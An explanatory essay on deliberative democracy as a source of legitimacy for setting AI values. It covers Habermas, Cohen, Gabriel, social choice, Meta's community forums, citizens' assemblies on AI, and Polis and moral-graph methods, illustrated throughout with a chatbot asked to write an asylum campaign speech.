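# Deliberative democracy as a source of legitimacy for setting AI values

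## Why deliberation might justify the values given to AI

Deliberative democracy is a family of political theories in which a collective decision gets its legitimacy from discussion among the people it binds. In that discussion, people exchange reasons as equals and may change their minds. Philosophers developed these theories in the 1980s and 1990s with laws and constitutions in mind. More recently, philosophers and AI researchers have applied them to choosing values for AI systems.

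Companies that build chatbots make such choices all the time. Suppose a user asks for a campaign speech arguing that her country should turn away asylum seekers, with no opposing arguments included. The developer has to decide in advance whether the model will write the speech as asked, write it and attach a note with the main counterarguments, or refuse. Thoughtful people would defend each of these policies, and the one the developer picks will govern a great many conversations.

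Alignment means making an AI system behave in line with chosen goals or principles. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, separates the technical task of getting a model to follow a rule reliably from the normative task of deciding which rule. MINT's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* summarises an argument by two of the group's researchers, Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov, that three methods lack political legitimacy on contested moral questions: crowdsourcing moral judgements, training on people's ratings of a model's answers, and training on a written list of principles, known as a constitution. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, answer that all three are ways of installing values, regardless of who chose them. Experts can write a constitution, and so can the public, as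 in Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI experiment. That seems right, but the complaint about legitimacy then applies to the choice of who picks the raters or drafts the list.

A decision about the speech can be correct without being legitimate. Suppose attaching counterarguments is the best policy, but one executive imposed it. A user who thinks the policy is wrong has no reason to accept it apart from its merits, which she disputes. A legitimate decision has a claim to acceptance even from people who think it mistaken, as an election result does from losing voters. Abiri's *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) instead uses "legitimacy" to mean a widespread belief that power is rightfully exercised. Its example is social media, where platforms gave more people a voice while the public increasingly questioned the platforms' right to set the rules. Deliberative theories concern legitimacy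 in the normative sense, which is whether a decision's claim to acceptance is justified, regardless of what people believe about it.

### Habermas and Cohen

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) gave the best-known statement of this idea in *Between Facts and Norms* (1992). According to his discourse principle, a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it as a participant in rational discourse. By "discourse" he means only talk in which people try to convince one another with reasons, under certain rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* sets out these rules. Anyone able to speak and act may take part. Participants may question or introduce any claim and voice their attitudes, desires and needs. Nobody may use coercion to stop them, inside or outside the discussion. For the campaign speech, the people affected include the asylum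 seekers it targets and the voters who will hear it, many of whom may never open the chatbot.

In *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy* (1989), the American philosopher Joshua Cohen described an ideal procedure for deliberation. Participants are free, bound only by the results of their deliberation and by its preconditions. They must give reasons for their proposals, and only reasons decide which proposals are accepted. They are equal under the formal rules, and existing wealth and power do not affect their chance to contribute. They aim for a consensus that each of them has reasons to accept, and they vote if they fail to reach one. For Cohen, an outcome is legitimate when equals could freely agree to it on the basis of reasons.

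In both accounts, the standard is an agreement people could reach, since no actual group has fully met these conditions. On its own, that standard would let a company's policy team imagine the discussion and report that everyone would have agreed with the team's conclusions. Habermas tried to prevent this. A person can apply Kant's test for a moral rule alone, but Habermas held that people must present a norm to the others it affects and hear their responses. His separate principle of democracy, which covers law, requires assent within a legislative process that is itself established by law.

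An imagined agreement may be fair but lack anyone's endorsement. People in a real discussion do endorse what they agree to, but the result may be unfair. They may have agreed because they were tired, misinformed or deferring to a confident speaker, and their agreement is supposed to bind people who were never there. Mini-publics, small groups chosen by lot to resemble a population, are the main practical attempt to combine fairness with actual endorsement.

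### Gabriel's argument from disagreement

Gabriel's 2020 paper gives the most careful argument for why a developer should seek people's agreement on an AI's values instead of looking for the right answer. He starts from what John Rawls called the fact of reasonable pluralism, which is that people who reason well and in good faith still end up with conflicting moral beliefs, and evidence and argument will not bring them to a single doctrine. Even someone who had found the true moral theory could not prove it to everybody else. A developer who builds one doctrine into a powerful system therefore imposes it on people who reasonably reject it, and if the technology is powerful enough, this may amount to domination.

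His solution is to require agreement only on principles for how AI should behave, not on morality as a whole. People may accept those principles for different reasons, which Rawls called an overlapping consensus. A civil libertarian might accept the speech with its attached note because it preserves the user's voice, and a religious conservative might accept it because it honours a duty of candour.

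Nothing so far favors deliberation over other methods, and Gabriel considers several ways to reach fair principles. One starts from human rights, which many traditions already endorse for different reasons. But the most widely supported rights mostly forbid things, and they do not settle whether to write the speech or annotate it. AI ethics codes have a similar problem. Gabriel cites a review of 84 codes that found convergence on five principles, including fairness and transparency, but substantial disagreement about what those principles mean.

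Another approach is Rawls's veil of ignorance, where people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or their place in society. Someone who might turn out to be either the campaigner or the asylum seeker has a reason to weigh both. Gabriel thinks people behind the veil would probably choose safety, more tentatively some human control, and perhaps rules that favour the worst off. Yet this agreement is hypothetical too, and a single philosopher could work it out alone.

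The remaining route is social choice, the study of how to combine individual views into a collective decision. Gabriel distinguishes between continuously adding up people's preferences and a democratic approach that relies on voting, discussion and civic engagement. Unlike the veil of ignorance, the democratic approach produces principles that people have actually endorsed, which he thinks can make those principles binding in a way that good arguments alone do not. He recommends combining the routes. His 2020 argument therefore supports fair process in general, with actual endorsement as one advantage of deliberation.

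Gabriel and Geoff Keeling took the point about process further in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025). In a talk of the same title, Gabriel (2025) objected to two popular targets for alignment, following human intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless". He argued that both give incomplete guidance and do too little to justify a system's behaviour to the people it affects. A model that simply follows the user's intentions would write the asylum speech without taking account of the asylum seekers' claims. Gabriel proposed instead aligning AI with whatever principles fair processes produce. Gabriel and Franklin, in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, suggest that impartial deliberation could identify such principles.

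Even a fair process imposes values on some people, because every policy for the speech, including refusal, will go against somebody's convictions. But it gives the losing side a reason to tolerate the result.

### Deliberation and aggregation

If endorsement is what matters, a vote would take much less time and effort than a discussion. Voting aggregates preferences, meaning that it takes them as they stand and combines them by a rule. The best-known difficulty with aggregation is a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950. It concerns rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking, whatever those individual rankings are. Arrow proved that no such rule can meet three conditions that seem mild: if everybody prefers one option to another, the group does too; the group's ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank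 those two; and no single person's ranking always prevails.

Majority voting shows the problem in miniature. Imagine three equally large groups of citizens deciding what the chatbot should do with the asylum speech:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Write it as asked | Write it with a note | Refuse |
| B | Write it with a note | Refuse | Write it as asked |
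| C | Refuse | Write it as asked | Write it with a note |

Two out of three groups prefer writing as asked over adding a note, two prefer adding a note over refusing, and two prefer refusing over writing as asked. Each option loses to another by majority vote, so whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the outcome.

Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) that AI developers should learn from social choice theory. Developers who train a model on ratings from people who disagree are already combining those people's views, often without having thought about the rule they use to do it. Social choice theory can help them decide who gives feedback, in what form, and how to combine it. Arrow's theorem rules out a perfect method, but some methods are still better than others, so the theorem doesn't undermine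 their case.

Deliberation may ease the difficulty by changing the preferences that go into the vote. Group C causes the circle because it ranks the note last, even though the note is the middle option between the most and least permissive policies. Perhaps its members find a company's continual commentary on other people's politics worse than either extreme. If discussion persuaded them to rank the note second, it would beat each of the other policies by two groups to one. The groups' preferences would then be "single-peaked", meaning that each group's support falls steadily on either side of its favourite point along a shared line. Simple majority voting on single-peaked preferences does not go round in circles.

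Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean (2013) checked whether this happens in practice. They used data from deliberative polls, Fishkin's method of surveying a random sample, briefing it, letting it deliberate and surveying it again. After deliberation, preferences were closer to single-peaked. The shift was larger on issues of low public salience and among participants who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. Participants came closer to agreeing on what the choice was about, but did not generally agree more about what to do. This is a more modest and more believable result than the consensus Cohen's procedure aims at.

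The finding suggests that deliberation may help more with some questions about AI values than with others. Few people have fixed opinions about when a chatbot should attach counterarguments, so discussion may do a lot to order the options. People are more likely to have fixed opinions about asylum policy, so a panel that drifts from the chatbot's rule to the politics behind it may gain less. Deliberation also does not replace aggregation. Somebody still has to count votes or draft a common text at the end, and in some projects, such as the Habermas Machine, a language model does the drafting.

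### Who is coerced, and by whom

In most discussions of AI values, the alternative to public deliberation is to let people who have studied ethics decide. Steingrüber and Baum, of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, ask what an advocate of democracy would have to show to justify preferring the public. Nobody can prove which answer is right, since reasonable people disagree about what is right and even about whether there is a single right answer. Such a proof would justify a rule for AI. Without one, advocates of democracy hope that a political justification can serve instead.

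One argument for letting the public choose AI's values is that it decides better. Condorcet's jury theorem offers mathematical support for this. If 101 independent voters are each right 55 per cent of the time, their majority is right about 84 per cent of the time, and with 1,001 voters it is right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Steingrüber and Baum are wary of the theorem because voters are rarely independent or reliably competent, a large panel of experts could invoke it too, and it assumes the kind of correct answer that democrats doubted in the first place. Deliberation also makes voters less independent, because people who discuss a question influence one another.

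They think the more promising defence concerns coercion. For it to succeed, a democrat must prove four claims:

1. The way a company aligns a model can coerce the model's users.
2. That coercion is unjustified.
3. A democratic procedure would justify it.
4. Expert choice could not avoid or justify it.

On the first claim, any coercion comes from the company, which acts through the model. Coercion can be indirect, since someone who controls your bank account can coerce you through it. But a refusal coerces only people who have no reasonable way around it. The user with the asylum speech can try a competing chatbot or write the speech herself. Steingrüber and Baum compare her to a customer of a vegan supermarket, who cannot buy meat there but can go to another shop. An assistant's refusal becomes coercive only when that assistant is the standard means of doing something, by law or in practice.

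This is their most damaging objection, and it largely succeeds in the case of the speech. But competition helps only if the competitors behave differently, and Steingrüber and Baum want safeguards against monopolies and against all systems sharing the same values. Competition also helps only users. An asylum seeker whom the speech describes as a criminal gains nothing from a second chatbot, which may write the speech if the first refuses. Her complaint is that nobody justified the policy to her. This is Gabriel's point, and it doesn't depend on showing that anyone was coerced.

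Easy exit for users weakens the case that anyone is coerced, but easy exit for the company weakens the deliberation. *Josh Cohen on Deliberation and Power* (2009) warns that parties who can leave easily will probably not submit to joint reasoning, and gives the example of firms that can move their investment elsewhere when discussions turn to labour standards. An AI company that invites the public to deliberate but keeps the right to ignore the result is in much the same position.

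The democrat starts from uncertainty about morality, which also makes it hard to be sure of the second claim, that such coercion would be unjustified. Steingrüber and Baum allow that we may be surer of some things than of others, but they put more weight on the possibility that experts could justify a rule without certainty. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord have proposed to "maximise expected choiceworthiness", which means scoring each option under each moral view, multiplying each score by the probability that the view is correct, and choosing the option with the highest total. In an invented example, one view has a 60 per cent probability and scores writing the speech at 10, adding a note at 6 and refusing at 0. The other has a 40 per cent probability and scores them at −10, 4 and 5. Adding a note has the highest total, 5.2 against 2 for each of the other options, although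 neither view ranks it first.

Gabriel has a good reply to this kind of method, which is that the result depends on the probabilities assigned by whoever runs the calculation. People who assign different but equally reasonable probabilities will get different answers. They will then disagree about the probabilities instead, and the expert will still have to convince them.

The third claim requires a democratic procedure to solve the problem, but every procedure rests on norms of its own, such as that votes count equally or that discussion excludes nobody. Some of the people affected may reasonably reject those norms, so the procedure itself needs justifying. Habermas gave a partial answer, which is that a person who argues against the rules of discourse is already relying on them, much as someone contradicts himself who says that it is raining and that he does not believe it. By his own account,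 this test helps to identify the rules but does not justify them, and few of his readers think that his attempt to derive a full moral principle from them works.

Equality is an especially hard norm to specify. Fabienne Peter argues that making it a condition of legitimacy leads to a dilemma. If only formal equality is required, people with less education, money or confidence will take part on worse terms. But if the organisers require real equality of resources and standing, they have settled some of the largest political questions before the deliberation begins.

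Steingrüber and Baum add that values everyone can accept may be too vague to be useful. A panel might agree unanimously that chatbots should be fair about politics, but the developer would still have to turn "fair" into a rule for the asylum speech, and would then again be imposing values on people who may not accept them.

Their objections to the fourth claim follow from the rest. Experts can also support a market of differently aligned models and appeal to rules for acting under uncertainty. Steingrüber and Baum recommend a mixture of expert judgment and citizen deliberation. Choosing a rule requires identifying the relevant reasons, judging their strength and combining them, and different people can do each part. Experts might collect what researchers know about political persuasion and electoral law, while citizens weigh it. This division seems sensible, though whoever collects the reasons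 has considerable influence over how they are weighed.

### When people agree on something unjust

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, object to basing AI values on public deliberation. They argue that majorities have often endorsed discrimination and that a sound process can still produce bad norms. Today, roughly 30 per cent of adults worldwide think a child needs physical punishment to grow up properly, and majorities reject homosexuality in countries with a combined adult population of well over two billion. Kazeev and Phan argue that a negotiation among people with such views may legitimise them. They would train models to be competent within fixed limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and let values vary only within those limits.

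A deliberative democrat can reply that these figures record survey answers, not the results of discussion among equals. The discourse principle requires that everyone affected could agree. That includes gay people in those countries, and nobody supposes that they would freely consent to their own persecution. Habermas also holds that citizens who want to govern themselves by law must grant one another basic rights, and that legitimate laws may not contradict basic moral principles. Cristina Lafont writes in *Is the Ideal of a Deliberative Democracy Coherent?* that decisions must be just and must be made by the people they govern.

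The reply defends the ideal of deliberation better than it defends any actual panel. On a panel of a few hundred citizens that decides by majority, nobody has a veto, and children, whom the first of those surveys concerns, will not be members. The reply is also disputed. Cohen doubted that a list of rights as rich as Habermas's follows from the discourse principle, and other critics hold that morality is constraining the procedure from outside. If they are right, the democrat also relies on a minimum set of moral constraints, and disagrees with Kazeev and Phan mainly about what belongs in it and who may revise it.

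Their minimum standard only partly settles how a model should handle the asylum speech. It allows a model to draft a persuasive pitch but not to fabricate a testimonial, so the model may not invent crime figures. The model could still write the rest of the speech, annotate it or decline. They accept that people may legitimately differ on trade-offs like this, but the developer still needs a defensible way to choose.

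## Random samples of citizens deliberating on AI

If a developer commissioned an opinion poll to find a defensible rule on the asylum speech, most respondents would spend a few seconds on a question they had never thought about. Frazier (2026) notes in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* that even on the broader question of how to regulate AI, polls give only a rough indication of what the public thinks of particular proposals. James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, developed the deliberative poll in the late 1980s to estimate what a population would think about an issue if its members had the time and information to consider it properly.

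### How a deliberative poll works

Meta held a deliberative poll on AI chatbots in October 2023 with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes each step.

Ideally, organisers begin by drawing people at random from the whole population, so that everyone has the same chance of a seat and nobody can campaign for one or pack the room with supporters. But people can decline, and organisers often draw from a narrower pool. Meta's forum relied on the polling firm YouGov, whose panels consist of people who have signed up to answer surveys. YouGov interviewed 16,344 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. A third of them were interested in taking part, and 1,545 eventually did. YouGov then weighted the results to match each country's population on characteristics such as age,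 gender and education, but weighting cannot correct for participants' greater willingness to spend a weekend discussing chatbots.

Participants first took a survey, rating most of the 38 proposals from 0 to 10. They then received a briefing, vetted by an advisory committee, with arguments for and against each proposal. Over one weekend they alternated between small video groups and plenary sessions. Software moderated the groups by managing the speaking queue, prompting people who had not volunteered to talk, intervening when someone was uncivil and moving the discussion through the proposals. Each group worked out questions for panels of experts with competing views. Afterwards, everyone took the survey again.

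Opinions can shift for reasons unrelated to the discussion, so the organisers also surveyed a control group twice. Its 1,108 members had expressed interest in the forum but received no invitation or briefing. The estimated effect of deliberating is:

(participants after − participants before) − (control group after − control group before)

For example, American participants' average support for letting chatbots use past conversations without telling the user fell by 0.97 points, from 5.11 to 4.15. In the American control group, it fell by 0.37 points. Deliberation therefore accounts for about 0.6 points of the drop, and the rest, more than a third, would probably have happened anyway.

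Even the comparison with the control group is imperfect. Only 39 per cent of the people invited to deliberate did so, while 74 per cent of the control group completed the second survey, so the participants were a more selective group. In Germany, the two groups already differed significantly on 13 of 36 proposals before the event.

A citizens' assembly also selects its members by lot, but they usually meet over several weekends, write their own recommendations and vote on them. In a deliberative poll, people rate proposals that the organisers have prepared, and they need not agree on anything. Several hundred people cannot easily draft a text together, so assemblies are smaller, which makes them worse at measuring public opinion. If half of a population supports a rule, support in a random sample of 400 will usually be within 5 percentage points of that figure. With 40 people, the margin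 is about 15 points. A random draw of 40 also has a 13 per cent chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 5 per cent of the population. Organisers can prevent this by balancing the draw, but only for the characteristics they choose to count.

### Meta's Community Forums

Meta introduced its community forums as "a new method for making decisions" in *Improving People's Experiences Through Community Forums* (2022). It had already run a pilot on climate misinformation with 257 people in five countries. Meta lists four forums since then, the first on the metaverse (shared virtual worlds) and the last two on AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf.

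| Date | Participants | Countries | Question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2022 | 6,488 | 32 countries | How far are platform owners responsible for acting against bullying and harassment in the metaverse? |
| October 2023 | 1,545 | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States | What principles should guide how generative AI engages with users? |
| October 2024 | 887 | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | How should AI agents personalise their help, and how should they and users interact? |
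| November 2025 | 503 | India, United States | How should people use AI agents, and where are they most valuable? |

The largest changes in the 2023 forum were about 16 percentage points. The share of American participants who opposed using past conversations without telling the user rose from 36 to 52 per cent, and the share of Spanish participants who wanted humanlike chatbots rose from 38 to 54 per cent. Across the four countries, participants were much more willing to accept a practice if the user knew about it. After deliberating, between 78 and 88 per cent supported using past conversations if users were informed and could see and delete their chat history.

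Most opinions moved much less. Chang and colleagues compared participants with the control group on 36 proposals in each of four countries, for a total of 144 comparisons. Deliberation had a statistically significant effect in thirty, whereas chance alone would produce about seven. Eleven of the thirty were in Spain and four in the United States. They argue that the unchanged opinions matter too, because people kept them after hearing the counterarguments. That is a fair point, although an ordinary survey would have given much the same answers on those questions.

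Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Meta in the November 2025 forum. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones. They became more open to these if the agent had to get approval before completing an action. They also preferred agents to ask users about their cultural norms instead of guessing.

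The companies had considerable control over which questions and options participants saw. Meta chose the four countries for the 2023 forum and decides which topics suit a forum. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* describes the 2025 forum's questions as ones "the AI industry is considering". Academics and non-profit organisations vetted the 2025 briefing for balance and accuracy, which can remove slanted arguments but does not add questions the sponsors left out. For example, the 2023 topics included how chatbots should use personal data to improve conversations, but not whether Meta should use those conversations to sell advertising.

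Meta credits the metaverse forum with a direct role in one product feature, "mute assist", which automatically detects speech in public virtual worlds. *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (Broxmeyer, 2024) explains that after the 2023 forum, Meta published the results and promised another forum in more countries. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* summarises what participants preferred but names no product that changed as a result. Meta says it uses forum findings to "inform" its decisions and will publish updates on their implementation, which leaves it free to reject any finding without explaining why.

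### Assemblies that advise governments

In July 2025 the council of Snohomish County, Washington, voted 3–1 to have a citizens' assembly advise it on the county government's use of AI. The organiser, Civic Genius, mailed 15,000 letters to random addresses and used software to select a representative group from the people who replied. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* reports that 40 residents began work in May 2026, while KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports 29 members. Each member received $500, and the organisers provided childcare.

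Over three weekends, members questioned experts, studied the county's existing AI tools and acted out scenes, including one in which a caller reporting a heart attack struggled with an automated emergency operator. They then wrote proposals and commented on each other's drafts. One group wanted the county to stop using any system with an error rate above 15 per cent, while others thought the limit should be closer to 5 per cent.

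Members voted anonymously, and a recommendation needed 80 per cent support to pass. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that they approved 35 of more than 50 proposals. These included telling residents when staff use AI to answer their emails, leaving final decisions to humans, and setting up an oversight board of independent technical experts, community members and county employees. A proposal that AI should not replace whole departments or types of job received 79 per cent, one vote short if all 29 members voted.

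The county had not promised to adopt the recommendations. Before the assembly met, the Herald's *Help the county write rules for AI's robots* (2026) reported that the council was expected to say which proposals it would and would not implement, and why. Council members later told KNKX that they would consider making the recommendations law. Richmond's *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI* (2026) reported that the council recognised the assembly's work in July 2026. If the council explained each refusal, residents could contest its reasons at a public hearing or an election, which Meta's users cannot do.

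The organisers had said members would start with a blank page, but some members found the scope narrow. When they raised the environmental effects of data centres, facilitators steered them back to matters the county controls directly. Several members wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and the facilitators eventually agreed to add them as an appendix. Members also wanted to question county staff, whom the county executive had kept away to protect the assembly's independence. Participants in a deliberative poll would have had less opportunity to challenge the scope, since their answers have to fit the questionnaire.

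In March 2024 Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, then headed by Audrey Tang, held a national deliberative poll on using AI to protect the integrity of online information. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab includes it in *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments*. The ministry sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers, and about 450 people deliberated online. The ministry sought their advice but kept the decision for itself. That July the legislature passed an anti-fraud law requiring large platforms to verify their advertisers. Tang presents the law as a result of the deliberation, but scam advertisements using faked celebrities had already put pressure on the government to act.

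### A global assembly on the pace of AI

Tang has since proposed something much more ambitious with Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower improvement in AI models, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed within hours. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) argue that such agreement will not stop the race. The companies say that slowing down would let China win, and the US and Chinese governments each fear that the other would exploit any restraint.

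Landemore and Tang think this situation resembles a "stag hunt", in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but each can catch a hare alone. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 4 to each country, racing is worth 3 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth 0. If a country thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p*, it expects 4*p* from slowing down and 3 from racing. It will slow down without being forced to, but only if it is more than 75 per cent confident that its rival will too.

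Landemore and Tang argue that this confidence requires a way to verify each side's behaviour and a witness all sides trust. Anthropic and OpenAI have pledged to give outside evaluators employee-like access to their systems. But a rival government has little reason to trust evaluators who are engaged by the companies and apply the companies' own risk thresholds. Landemore and Tang therefore propose a global citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments.

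Their argument depends on the payoffs. If a government assigns a lasting lead a payoff of 5, more than it assigns a shared slowdown, it will race even when certain that its rival will hold back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which a trusted witness cannot resolve. Independence would also be hard to achieve, because organisers would probably need the Chinese government's permission to recruit a random sample in China. The members could not inspect AI systems themselves, so they would still depend on the evaluators.

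### Policy about AI and the values of a model

The Snohomish, Taiwanese and global proposals all concern policy about AI, such as who may use it, what they must disclose and how fast companies may develop it. A model's values are the standards that govern its answers. Policy and values can overlap, since a rule that chatbots must identify themselves is both a policy and an instruction to a model. But policy usually comes from an authority accountable to an existing public. Snohomish County's rules apply to its own government, and residents can vote out the council. A rule about the asylum speech applies wherever the company offers its chatbot, and the people it affects have no common government.

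Meta's 2023 forum came closer to choosing a model's values. After deliberation, between 33 and 41 per cent of participants in each country agreed that an AI assistant should be able to respond in ways, or on topics, that some people might find offensive. But speeches for and against admitting asylum seekers would each offend some people, and the developer would still have to decide whose offence counts and whether adding counterarguments makes such a speech more acceptable.

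### Do confident speakers take over?

In *Against Deliberation* (1997), the American political scientist Lynn Sanders argued that discussion between formal equals can reproduce the inequalities in their society. She drew on research into American juries, in which men, white people and better-educated jurors tended to have more influence. She thought giving everyone a turn to speak would not be enough, because listeners may take some speakers less seriously whatever they say. She also argued that deliberation rewards a calm, general style of argument, which people with more education have had more practice with.

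Meta's forum addressed the part of this objection that concerns speaking time by using software to manage the queue and prompt quiet members. If educated participants had still led the discussion, the others should have moved towards their views. Chang and colleagues found no such general pattern. Gaps between education groups mostly stayed similar, and Americans with only a primary education moved further from everyone else on whether chatbots may be offensive. But that American group had about 11 people and the equivalent Spanish group had four, so these comparisons are very weak evidence.

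*Deliberative Distortions?* (2022), by Robert Luskin, Gaurav Sood, James Fishkin and Kyu Hahn, provides better evidence. It examined 2,601 pairings of a discussion group with an issue, taken from 21 deliberative polls, and found no routine or strong movement towards the views of socially advantaged members. Fishkin was assessing his own method, but the study covers far more discussions than any single forum. It weakens the claim that privileged speakers usually determine the outcome, but it does not measure whether people listened to one another with equal respect, which was Sanders's deeper concern. Moderation also cannot help people who do not take part. Only four of the 414 Spanish participants had no more than a primary education, a far smaller share than among Spanish adults. Weighting those four people's survey answers does not give the other participants more of their arguments to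 consider.

### Why should everyone else accept the result?

Suppose a panel deliberates well and comes to support adding counterarguments to the asylum speech, while most of the country still opposes adding them. Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that the majority has no good reason to defer to the panel. The panel resembled the country when it first met, but its members then changed their minds for reasons that the rest of the public hasn't considered, so asking the public to accept their conclusion means asking for blind deference. Lafont would have such panels inform and challenge public debate, and leave the decision to the wider public.

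Fishkin argues that a deliberative poll shows what the public would think under good conditions, so its conclusions deserve weight as recommendations. That gives outsiders a reason to reconsider their views, provided they can find out what persuaded the panel. *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, itself says that people affected by a policy should be able to understand the reasons for it. Yet Chang and colleagues mainly reported ratings and left participants' arguments for later reports. A Spanish reader would learn that support for humanlike chatbots had risen by 16 points, but very little about why.

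Landemore's *Open Democracy* (2020) defends giving randomly selected assemblies real power. Elected legislatures also make decisions for people who took no part in the debate, and selection by lot gives everyone an equal chance to serve. The public can authorise an assembly in advance, follow its work and, on some questions, vote on its proposals in a referendum. These arguments are good when a political community has set up the assembly, but much weaker for a company forum. Only members of YouGov's panels in four countries could be selected for Meta's 2023 discussions, and no public had authorised Meta to hold them on its behalf.

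## How software combines many opinions

A company could answer part of this complaint by admitting everyone who wants to take part, but ordinary discussion doesn't work with that many people. A thousand people who each speak for one minute need almost 17 hours, with no time for replies. *Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) describes the usual trade-off as "meaningful deliberation for the few, or superficial participation for the many". Several research groups have built software to avoid this trade-off. Their systems differ in what people contribute (votes, values or paragraphs of opinion) and in how much participants interact.

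### Polis

Polis is an open-source website, first developed in 2012, where people vote on each other's opinions. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) explain the method in *Polis*. An organiser poses a question and may add a few opening statements. Participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's, which appear one at a time. They cannot reply to a statement, so they have little opportunity to argue.

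The software stores the votes in a table, with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Hardly anyone votes on every statement, so it fills each gap with the average vote on that statement, and it leaves out people who have voted fewer than seven times. It then reduces the table to a two-dimensional map on which people who vote alike are close together. A clustering algorithm divides the map into between two and five opinion groups. These groups come entirely from the votes, so Polis does not need data on anyone's age or party.

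Polis can then rank statements by "group-aware consensus". For each group, it estimates the chance that a member agrees with the statement:

(agree votes in the group + 1) ÷ (all votes in the group + 2)

The added numbers make the estimate one half when nobody in the group has voted. The consensus score is the product of these estimates across all groups.

Suppose 1,000 people discuss the asylum speech and fall into groups of 800 and 200. Statement A says the chatbot should write the speech and offer counterarguments if the user wants them. Statement B says it should write the speech and leave it at that. With this many votes, the added numbers barely matter, so the table ignores them:

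| Statement | Agreement in group of 800 | Agreement in group of 200 | Pooled vote | Group-aware consensus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 90% | 85% | 89% | 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765 |
| B | 95% | 70% | 90% | 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.665 |

B wins the pooled vote because the larger group's enthusiasm outweighs the smaller group's doubts, but A wins on consensus. *Group Informed Consensus*, from the Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit behind Polis, explains that one small group united against a statement can keep its score low even if every other group is unanimously in favour. The formula ignores the size of the groups, so 20 people would affect the score as much as 200 if the software recognised them as a group.

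The score also depends on the number of groups. A statement that 90 per cent of every group supports scores 0.81 with two groups and only 0.59 with five. Splitting a group lowers the score of every statement that lacks unanimous support, so a score of 0.6 may indicate broad agreement in one conversation and a serious split in another.

The best-known use of Polis was in vTaiwan, a consultation process that Taiwanese volunteers ran with their government. In 2015 it considered Uber, whose drivers were carrying passengers without taxi licences. Voters first split into a group that sided with Uber and one that sided with the taxi trade, but both groups supported statements about safety, insurance and fair regulation. In 2016 the government created a legal category for app-booked taxis with licensed drivers. vTaiwan had also brought Uber, taxi companies and officials together in a public meeting,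 so Polis was probably only partly responsible for the outcome.

Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, found that Polis's consensus score can rank a statement that most of the larger group doesn't support above one that has majority support in both groups. For example, suppose two groups make up 70 and 30 per cent of participants, and two statements each have 60 per cent support overall. The first has 60 per cent support in both groups and scores 0.36. The second has the support of everyone in the smaller group but only 43 per cent of the larger one, and it scores 0.43. Remesh, a similar platform, scores each statement by its lowest approval rate in any group, which puts the first one ahead by 0.60 to 0.43.

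Both platforms also rely on a single division of the participants. People who agree about asylum may disagree about how much power companies should have, and a statement that appeals to both sides on asylum may deepen the disagreement about companies. Blair and colleagues propose treating every other statement as a possible dividing line, checking whether the statement being scored has support on both sides, and averaging the results. In their tests, missing votes affected these scores less than they affected Polis's. *Computing Consensus* (2026) argues that the creators of Polis are promoting a particular idea of democracy along with the software. The choice of formula supports that argument, since each formula defines common ground differently.

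Polis gives participants more control over the agenda than Meta's forum did, because they write most of the proposals. Organisers still choose the question and can remove statements. However, Polis leaves out most of the discussion. A participant may discover that her opponents share one of her views, but she cannot ask them why, so the process is closer to aggregation than to deliberation.

### The moral graph

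A vote for statement B does not show whether the voter cares about free speech or just dislikes being lectured. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman of the Meaning Alignment Institute, a non-profit research group, tried to collect the underlying values. A chatbot shows each participant a difficult request from a user and asks how an AI should respond. It keeps asking what the participant would pay attention to in such a situation until it can describe a value that the participant recognises as their own.

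Participants then read a short story about someone who used to act on one value in a given context and now acts on another, and judge whether that person has become wiser. For the asylum speech, someone who once cared only about helping users speak freely might come to care also about whether listeners can judge the speech for themselves. If enough participants judge that person wiser, the software draws an arrow from the first value to the second. The network of arrows is called the "moral graph", and a model should follow the values that rank highest in each context.

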